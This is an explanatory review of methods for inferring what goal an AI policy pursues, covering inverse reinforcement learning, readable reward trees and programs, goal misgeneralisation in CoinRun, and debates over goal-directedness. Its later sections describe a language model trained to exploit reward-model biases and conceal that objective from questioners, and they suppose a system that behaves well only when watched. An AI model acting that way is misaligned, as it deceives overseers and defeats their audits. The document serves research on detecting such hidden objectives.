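The choice of prompts also affects how well the reward is recovered. The toxicity studies used prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, so differences in toxicity between responses appeared often. Patel and colleagues found that the recovered reward moved further from the true one when fewer pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one. Joselowitz and colleagues advise anyone studying an unfamiliar model to choose prompts that bring out the property of interest, which requires already suspecting what that property is.

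The form of the reward also limits what can be recovered. In the three toxicity studies, the recovered reward depends only on the response. This is adequate for toxicity, but such a reward can't represent a preference for summaries that are short relative to the article, or for wording that the article doesn't contain. The reward in *IR³* also depends on the prompt, so it could represent both preferences.

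All four studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the main model in *IR³* dates from 2023. They compared single responses, which in Bou and colleagues' experiments were about 20 tokens long, so the results may not apply to a model doing long tasks with many steps. Three of the four studies come from overlapping teams at Imperial College London. Joselowitz and colleagues presented theirs at a conference in 2025, while the other three appear to be preprints. No outside group seems to have replicated any of the four studies.

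The researchers also knew the true reward when they chose their prompts, features and measures of success. An analyst with an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that help. None of the four studies asked a second team that didn't know the reward to work out what the models had been trained for.

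## Can people read and use a recovered reward?

AIRL returns its reward as a neural network, so it explains one network with another. Researchers can turn learned rewards into more readable forms, such as decision trees and short programs, and have used these to find mistakes in small environments. But they have mostly judged the readability themselves, and there is much less evidence about how well other people can predict a model's behaviour from a reward.

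Anyone who has a reward network can enter two summaries and see which scores higher, but the scores don't explain the difference. Xie and colleagues looked for patterns by averaging the scores for each part of speech, and *IR³* divided its reward into features with a sparse autoencoder. Other researchers have changed the form of the reward or how they present it to people.

### Picking a simpler equivalent reward

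Potential shaping prevents an observer from identifying a unique reward, but it also lets an analyst choose the most readable version. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) add a shaping term to any reward r and adjust its potential to make the new reward, r′, as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average of |r′|, which favours rewards close to zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The method only needs to evaluate r, so it works on any network.

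Jenner and Gleave tested the method in a 10×10 grid where the agent earned 1 point at the goal square and nothing elsewhere. When they disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, including a random one, the method recovered a reward close to the original each time. It failed on the rewards that AIRL had learned in their grids, which stayed far from the true reward. They take this as a sign that AIRL's rewards differed from the true reward by more than shaping. That fits the maze results of Gleave and colleagues, where AIRL's rewards matched the true reward poorly even without shaping.

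There may also be more than one simplest version. Suppose a summariser can write only "Council closes pool", which earns 1, or "Council closes school", which earns 0.2, and γ is 1. If every transition counts equally, either giving 0.8 points for "pool" or taking away 0.8 points for "school", with nothing for any other word, makes |r′| as low as possible. A reader might conclude from the first version that the summariser favours pools and from the second that it avoids schools, although both describe the same behaviour.

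### Rewards as decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the situation, such as whether a car is less than 1.16 units from its goal, and gives a fixed reward at the end of each branch (a leaf). *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) presents an algorithm that learns such trees from people's choices between pairs of runs. The algorithm repeatedly adds the test that best accounts for the estimated quality of the runs, then removes tests that aren't worth the extra complexity. For one maze, the final tree had nine leaves. The method isn't IRL, but an analyst could fit the same kind of tree to the output of an AIRL network.

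In one experiment, 62 people compared runs of a simulated car, and an algorithm learned a reward tree from their comparisons. Policies trained on the tree sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. After seeing the policy fail, Bewley and Lecue examined the tree and found the cause. The tree rewarded being near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting height and, in some places, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most successful runs it had driven straight ahead, so the algorithm had treated a common feature of successful runs as part of the aim. The participants never had to interpret the tree themselves.

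Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) report in *Reward Learning with Trees* that trees with about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural networks in simulated aircraft handling.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, came closer to showing that people can use a tree to predict something new. In one task, CartPole, a cart must balance a pole without leaving its track. They learned a reward from comparisons of random runs, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The resulting tree had a clear test for the pole's angle but not for the cart's position. A reader could therefore expect a policy trained on this reward to do well in the middle of the track and badly near the end.

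This turned out to be right. From the usual starting position, policies trained on the tree scored between 191 and 200 out of 200. When they started at the edge of the permitted track, they scored 8 or 9, while policies trained on the true reward averaged 172. A neural network trained on the same comparisons had the same fault and averaged 21, but the researchers could find this out only by training a policy on it. However, they knew the data were biased, so they knew where to look.

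### The cost of a readable reward

Unlike ordinary trees, Kalra and Brown's trees give a probability of going left or right at each branching point. This makes them easier to train and allows two ways of calculating the reward. One follows the most probable path to a single leaf, which a person can read as a short list of tests. The other averages all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching them, so its result can't be reduced to such a list.

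The table shows how well new policies performed on the true reward after training on each version. In the digit grids, each square shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward, and the figures are percentages of the best possible return. The Atari figures are averages of the middle half of scores. Kalra and Brown trained the Atari trees in two ways, and the table gives the better result for each.

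| Task | Tree, single path | Tree, all leaves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with digits 0 to 3 | 95.3% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Grid with digits 0 to 9 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The readable version did about four percentage points worse in the digit grids and lost most of the score in the Atari games. In Breakout, though, the comparison depends on the type of average. With all results included, the tree that used all its leaves averaged 83.5 and the neural network 58.3, because a few of the tree's runs scored extremely high.

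The figures may also understate the effort of reading these trees, because even a single path can be hard to read. The tree for digits 0 to 9 has 15 branching points, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret. Each branching point applies a weight to each of an image's 784 pixels, so a reader needs a picture of the weights to guess what it tests.

AIRL may infer the wrong reward, and a tree could add a second error by describing the recovered reward inaccurately. An analyst can measure the second error by comparing the tree with the reward network, for instance with the EPIC distance. A small distance would mean that the tree accurately describes the recovered reward, but that reward could still be a bad description of the expert.

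### Contrasting two runs

People may find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour than to read a whole reward function. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) applies this idea to a reward learned by AIRL. The environment is a burning building where an agent moves around, rescues people and reduces the fire. Each explanation shows part of a run and an alternative that starts in the same state but continues differently, with the average reward of each.

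A search tries many continuations to find the alternative. It favours pairs that are short and similar but have very different rewards. It also favours starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions, alternatives the policy might plausibly produce, and pairs that add something to the ones already shown.

To measure how informative the pairs were, Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of a human reader. They trained it on the explanations, then had it predict the rewards of new runs. They report that the explanations brought its predictions closer to the learned reward, including in unfamiliar situations, though the predictions remained imperfect. This shows that the pairs contain usable information, but a person looking at a handful of them might learn much less than a network that can train on a thousand.

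Shaping can also make such pairs misleading. In the earlier shaped reward for three-word summaries, "Council" earned 0.6, after which "closes" earned 0 and "shuts" earned −0.6. If a pair stopped after two words, the average reward would be 0.3 for "Council closes" and zero for "Council shuts". A reader would conclude that the summariser prefers "closes", although the original reward treats the two openings equally. For text, it would be safer to continue both versions to the end and compare their total rewards, because with γ = 1 shaping changes both totals by the same amount.

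### Rewards as program code

Sapora and colleagues combine AIRL's way of judging a reward with a language model that writes it as a Python program. Their method, GRACE, works as follows:

1. Show the language model some of the expert's runs and some random ones, and have it write several candidate reward functions.
2. Score each candidate with AIRL's discriminator loss, which is better when the reward separates expert states from the others.
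3. Give the language model a promising candidate and examples that it scored wrongly, and ask for a corrected version.
4. Keep the best candidates and repeat.
5. If necessary, train a policy on the best reward, add its runs to the negative examples, and continue the search.

The table compares policies trained on GRACE's rewards with policies trained on the true reward and with AIRL in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It gives average returns over five runs. AIRL learned from 200 demonstrations.

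| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 6512 |

The programs did much better than AIRL on Ant and about equally well on Hopper and Walker. They did worse on Humanoid, so the paper's claim that GRACE matches or beats the baselines on every task isn't quite right. Humanoid has the most complex state, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles long lists of numbers poorly.

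BabyAI is a set of grid tasks with written instructions, such as to go to a red ball. A single policy trained on many of these tasks succeeded 92% of the time with GRACE's reward and 95% with the true reward. GAIL, the imitation method related to AIRL, reached 31%, although it had 2,000 demonstrations per task and GRACE had eight. On the task "open the door matching the key", GRACE reached 35%, against 79% for the true reward.

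On another door task, a policy trained on GRACE's reward reached 100% success, compared with 39% for one trained on the true reward. The true reward gives points only for success, while GRACE's programs often give partial credit for progress, which probably made the task easier to learn. A policy's success therefore doesn't show that GRACE recovered the true reward.

They also tried three tasks in the clock app of AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. GRACE's rewards perfectly separated expert from negative examples in a related set of recordings. The negative recordings came from other apps, though, so a reward could have separated many of them just by recognising the clock app, which weakens this evidence. The paper gives only a learning curve, averaged over the three tasks, for the policies trained on these rewards.

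### Reading the programs

The programs in the paper vary widely in how much a reader can learn from them. One BabyAI reward gives 100 points when the object named in the instruction is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise a fraction of a point that grows as the agent approaches. Anyone who can read Python can see what counts as success and which part only guides the agent towards it.

The program for setting a phone timer is longer but also readable. It gives a small reward for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit, and 100 points for the correct time. It gives the 100 points whether or not the timer has started, so a reader can predict that a policy trained on it might enter the time without starting the timer.

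The Hopper program is harder to use. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbered measurements, such as "feature 0" and "feature 5", without naming them. Some of its comments are also wrong. One comment says that negative values of feature 0 earn a strong bonus, but the code adds the negative value, which lowers the reward. In the printed code, a value of −1 contributes −2.5 points, a value of 1 contributes −2, and a value of 0 contributes nothing. The policies trained with GRACE still performed well on Hopper, so testing a policy wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. It is safer to run the code on a few values than to rely on the comments.

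A summariser's reward could be written as a program that calculates the length of a summary and the share of its word pairs that don't appear in the source text, then combines the two. Readers could see from the weights how much the reward favours brevity and paraphrase. But if a language model writes the program, it might draw on general information about what people want from summaries and produce a plausible reward for a good summariser, rather than the reward this one is optimising. Testing the method on control models trained only for brevity or only for paraphrase would help to detect this.

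### What people predicted from an explanation

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested people on decision trees that described a policy rather than a reward. Participants saw an agent's position in a maze and used a tree to predict its next move from five options. A "complete" tree always gave the move, while a "contrastive" tree gave it only where the agent differed from a simple policy that participants had memorised, and otherwise showed that the agent did the same as that policy.

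The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 each answered eight questions, four with each kind of tree. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten. The table shows how often participants were right:

| Size of the complete and contrastive trees | Complete tree | Contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% |
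| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% |
| Both large | 90% | 80% |

Accuracy never differed significantly between the two kinds of tree. Participants answered significantly faster with complete trees when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. They were never significantly faster with contrastive trees, even when those were about half the size of the complete ones.

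The trees matched the policy in at least 99% of the sampled states, so nearly all the wrong answers came from people misreading an accurate explanation, even though they had passed a practice test. The study had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show how much the trees helped.

The result matters for recovered rewards because the log-ratio between an expert and its reference policy is also a contrastive explanation. A reader can only use the log-ratio to predict what the expert will write if they know what the reference policy would write. Narayanan and colleagues' participants only had to remember one simple rule, but nobody can memorise a language model's reference policy.

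Contrasts may work better when the question is a comparison. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amitai and Amir in which people had to choose the better of two agents. A summary of where the agents disagreed helped people more than a separate summary of each agent. A log-ratio might similarly help people see what training changed.

On rewards themselves, Bewley and colleagues mention a 2022 comparison of explanation techniques by Sanneman and Shah, who used measures designed around human understanding.

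### Compared with examples and policy trees

The two obvious alternatives to a recovered reward are to show people selected examples of the model's behaviour, or to approximate its policy with a decision tree. Narayanan and colleagues cite 2019 studies by Huang and others and by Lage and others as evidence that global explanations help people anticipate an agent's actions. Huang and others' explanations consisted of example behaviour. Each kind of explanation requires the reader to do something different:

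| Explanation | How a reader predicts a choice | Where this is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Selected examples | Generalise from similar cases | Cases unlike the examples |
| Policy tree | Follow the tests to an action | A changed environment, or a policy too complex for a small tree |
| Reward | Score the options and compare them | Tasks where the results of an action are hard to work out |

In a maze, the policy tree is the easiest to use because it gives the next move directly, whereas a reader with the reward has to plan a route. If someone moves a wall, though, a reader who follows the tree may walk into it, while the reward still shows where the agent would try to go.

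Rewards are easier to use with text, because a reader comparing two finished summaries only has to score them and doesn't have to plan. In the earlier example with four kinds of summary, a reader who knows the expert's weights of 1.39 for brevity and 0.41 for paraphrase can work out that short copied summaries are 2.7 times as common as long paraphrased ones. Ten random examples would typically include about three short copied summaries and one long paraphrased one, too few to estimate the ratio with any confidence. An analyst could help by selecting examples in which brevity and paraphrase conflict, but only if they already suspected that these two properties matter.

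A decision tree that determined every word of a summary would be far too large to read, but a small one might still predict the kind of summary, for example by testing whether the article is long.

To compare explanations directly, researchers could randomly assign people to see examples, a policy tree, a reward or no explanation, then ask them to predict which of two summaries the model is more likely to write for articles they haven't seen. Another group should see a reward recovered from a different model, to check whether people are learning about this model or just applying common sense about summaries. If people were right 60% of the time without an explanation and 70% with one, the study would need about 350 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each person gave several answers, because one person's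 answers tend to be right or wrong together.

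## Does a reward that fits the behaviour show that the policy has that goal?

A good fit shows that a policy acted as if it were pursuing the recovered reward in the situations that the analyst observed. To conclude that the policy has that goal, the analyst needs three premises:

1. The behaviour is close to optimal for some reward.
2. Among the rewards that fit, the recovered one is right.
3. The policy would follow this reward in new situations too.

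Finding a reward that fits a policy's behaviour is easy, since some reward fits even the behaviour of a bottle cap. The fit is informative only if the analyst limits the candidates beforehand, for instance to rewards based on a few named features, so that it was possible for none of them to fit.

Picking the right reward is harder than finding one that fits the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of ambiguity that Amin and Singh distinguished in 2016. Representational ambiguity, such as not knowing the reward's scale, doesn't affect predictions. Experimental ambiguity arises when different rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every observed situation but to different behaviour elsewhere. An analyst who confuses such rewards will make wrong predictions about those other situations.

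### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and where reaching it ended the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents were still good at getting past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

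This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than its training reward. The training reward in CoinRun was what the researchers intended, so checking it for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

IRL on the training levels would not have revealed it either. Suppose one candidate reward gives 10 points for touching the coin and another gives 10 points for reaching the end. In a training level the agent does both at the same moment, so each trajectory earns the same total under both rewards. The maximum-entropy model therefore assigns each trajectory the same probability under both, and even 100,000 demonstrations would not change the odds between the two rewards.

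AIRL would still return a reward, and that reward might match the training reward perfectly on the training levels. An analyst could then report that the agent had learned to pursue the coin, when it had learned to run to the end of the level.

The recovered reward for a moved coin would depend on how the reward network generalises, which may differ from how the policy does. Langosco and colleagues found such a difference in their own agents. Their training algorithm, PPO, trains a "critic" alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. So the policy had learned to move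 right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall. If a critic trained alongside the policy can generalise differently from it, so can a discriminator trained afterwards.

### Demonstrations that would separate the goals

The analyst needs to run the same agent in levels where the two rewards favour different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "proxy-distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the proxy goal there and do worse on the true goal as a result. For example, if fetching the coin requires a detour, an agent that pursues the coin might skip it 10% of the time, and one that pursues the end of the level might skip it 80% of the time. Each skipped coin multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing the end of the level by 8, so three skipped coins multiply them by 512.

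A level where the coin lies on the way to the end is much less useful. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have collected it more often just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than because it was seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues likewise calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident.

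The new demonstrations must come from the original agent. Changing the training levels can produce a better agent, but recordings of that agent can't show what the original was pursuing. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the resulting agents were much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to pursue them anywhere.

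Each new level also distinguishes between only some of the possible goals. Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't pursuing it, but the permeable wall was needed to tell whether the agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to pursue the colour more than the shape.

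### Is a mismatch an error or a discovery?

Suppose an analyst runs the agent trained to collect coins in levels where the coins have been moved, and IRL returns a reward for moving right. This reward doesn't match the training reward, but it correctly describes the agent. The same mismatch could result from too few demonstrations, a badly trained novice or a wrong assumption about how the agent chooses actions.

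To tell which, the analyst can set aside new levels where the recovered reward and the training reward favour different choices, and see which of them predicts the agent's behaviour:

| What predicts the agent's choices in the new levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the recovered reward | The agent learned to pursue something other than the training reward |
| Only the training reward | The method failed |
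| Both | The levels don't separate the two rewards after all |
| Neither | The method failed and the agent didn't learn the training reward, or the agent can't cope with these levels |

A suitable control would be an agent that was trained with coins throughout the levels and goes out of its way to collect them in new levels. If IRL also returns a reward for moving right for this agent, its result for the first agent is not evidence of that agent's goal.

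*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* describes something close to such a control. Language models read about a person who had, for example, tasted a friend's cake and privately rated it from one to five stars, then chose which of eight phrases the person would say. The researchers used these choices to infer how much weight each model gave to being informative, to being kind, and to projecting a certain balance between the two. When a prompt told the models to be informative rather than kind, or the reverse, the inferred weights shifted in predictable ways. The method could therefore detect a known change of goal from behaviour alone, at least when that goal was one of the three the researchers had included.

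### The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. On this view, the agent in CoinRun has the goal of moving right because that description best predicts its behaviour across all the levels, including those with a permeable wall, whatever else is true of the network.

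Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. They describe an "agent" by a reward, together with the assumption that it usually takes one of the best actions for that reward. With even odds at the start, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

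where p_agent is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the agents under consideration, and p_device is the same for devices.

For example, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so the stone is better described as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as having a goal. Describing AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, as a device would take an enormous list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what the network does, even when it doesn't search ahead.

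The averaging favours simple explanations. In Orseau and colleagues' grid world, a device reacts to its last move and the square in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules, but there are only four possible goals. If one goal and one rule fit a long run equally well, the goal is much more probable, because the starting probability is divided among far fewer goals than rules.

Langosco and colleagues used the same calculation to define goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when the policy earns a low training reward in the new situation but p_agent is higher than p_device. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of more than 0.999 that a policy that kept going to the goal's old location was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points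 out that the definition leaves open what counts as a low reward. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly a policy pursues a given reward. For a single choice among k actions, their score is

max over b of E[ log π_b(a|s) − log(1/k) ]

Here π_b is the maximum-entropy policy for the reward, b sets how consistently it follows that reward, and the average is over the actions the real policy takes. The score measures how much better π_b predicts those actions than random guessing does. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

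The score doesn't depend on the unit of reward, because b adjusts to it. It is zero for anything the policy can't affect. But b can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. A reader therefore needs the sign of b as well as the score.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues suggests that the reward that best predicts a policy's behaviour can be narrower than the one the policy was built to maximise. In a grid with a cliff, they computed optimal policies for goals of one to four squares. With more goal squares, the score for the true reward fell, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence that the policy was pursuing that reward. The score for the best reward a neural network could find stayed high. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted their behaviour better. IRL on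 these policies might therefore return the narrower reward, and on the predictive view that would be a good answer until something blocked the nearest squares.

The result also depends on what the reward is allowed to refer to. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how much a language model pursues the text it writes would not be very insightful. For a summariser, the reward would have to refer to chosen properties of the text, such as brevity or paraphrase.

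### The view that a goal must be inside the network

Other researchers look for goals in the network's internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability to reach its goal, and so could appear not to have that goal. A system with a harmful goal might also behave well during a test because doing so serves the goal. For example, a summariser that behaved differently only when nobody was checking its output would produce harmless-looking data for IRL. The paper also cites proofs by Bellot and others (2025) that behaviour reveals an agent's goals only to a limited extent when its internal model of the world is wrong or its circumstances change.

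Defenders of the predictive view can reply that all these cases involve behaviour in some situation. A system that behaves well only when observed will behave differently when it isn't, and the correct goal predicts both. They can add that nobody would call an internal signal a goal unless changing it changed what the system did. Those who look inside the network can answer that an analyst can't test every situation and that some are too dangerous to try, but the network's workings might show what it would do in them. MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure is behavioural, accept that understanding the learned algorithm could identify a goal more reliably under changed conditions, but consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

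*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) combines the two approaches. It examines a policy's internals but keeps Dennett's idea that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both approaches. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always describe the goal in finer detail. Examining the mouse's internal mechanisms may not help, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. A mouse may also find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case cheese is its goal partly because of the environment. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

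To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. But many different sets of weights can compute the same function, which makes the task particularly hard to identify from raw weights. The experiment didn't test activations, the signals inside a network as it processes an input.

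It is a real problem that a goal can be described in ever finer detail, but this doesn't make every attribution arbitrary. Whether a summariser aims at fewer words or fewer characters matters only when the two conflict, and an analyst can build such cases if someone needs to know. When the coin was moved, "move right" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "collect the coin".

### A maze solver with more than one goal

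Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the activations of a policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese it had to reach was always within a 5×5 area in the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers looked at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Three distances between the cheese, this square and the corner predicted which way the policy went with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the choice was partly systematic. An analyst who fitted one fixed preference to all these mazes would infer that the policy favours the cheese by about 0.9 (the natural logarithm of 71.4/28.6), and would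 treat every trip to the corner as a random mistake.

The policy was also more likely to choose the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even when the number of steps to reach it was the same. An agent that planned its route using one fixed reward for the cheese and another for the corner would choose based on the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. This suggests that no pair of fixed rewards would describe the policy well.

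At one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these channels with ones from another maze. This changed the policy's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also often send the policy towards a chosen part of the maze by raising one activation out of 32,768.

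This is better evidence for a cheese-seeking goal than a fitted reward alone, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. But the evidence is incomplete. Moving the real cheese redirected the policy more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. And the researchers knew to look for cheese because they had already seen the behaviour.

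### Mistaken beliefs and useless keys

IRL normally assumes that the expert knows its environment. In a related test, Arghal and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, text maps of grids and asked it to move to a goal square. They trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, with about 70% accuracy per square. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been competent moves based on a wrong map. An analyst who ignored this could infer a reward for reaching squares where the model's internal map wrongly placed the goal.

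In the most maze-like grids, the match rate with the reconstructed map was only 37%, and random moves would match about a quarter of the time if one of the four moves is right. The real map also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed one. Editing activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited all layers at once, so they regard the causal role of these internal maps as unproven.

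The same study found that the model was attracted to keys. When there was no door to unlock, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. IRL could reasonably return a small reward for keys here. That reward would not match the task in the prompt, but it would correctly describe the model's behaviour, whether or not one calls the key a goal.

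### A language model with a hidden objective

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and others, March 2025). Marks and others trained a language model to exploit biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri and colleagues later built a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B.

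They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a liking for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places. Then they trained it to prefer responses that exploited 47 of these biases, leaving out the other five. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

In the second stage, the model might have learned a list of separate habits, or it might have learned to pursue whatever it believes reward models score highly. A reward fitted to the trained biases could not distinguish these explanations, just as ordinary CoinRun levels can't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. The model also exploited the five omitted biases, which a list of habits wouldn't include, and this supports the more general goal. A model given plain supervised training on high-scoring responses instead did not generalise to the omitted biases.

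After the last stage of training, the model almost never admitted its objective when questioned, even if the questioner already knew it. Two indirect techniques, including having the model write the user's side of the conversation, also failed, although Marks and others had used them to get relevant information from their model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. But the model still exploited the biases as often as before. IRL relies on what a model does, so this concealment wouldn't defeat it if the analyst happened to include the right prompts and features. A model that stopped the behaviour whenever it might be observed would be much harder to catch.

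Sheshadri and colleagues also searched the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. One feature became active when the model exploited different biases, and also when it processed the invented documents about them. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism, which could not be seen from the model's answers or a list of those behaviours. But in the original Llama model the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers are unsure whether finding it would have led an auditor to the objective. A feature can also accompany a behaviour without causing it. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model stopped exploiting biases, including the five it had never been trained to exploit.
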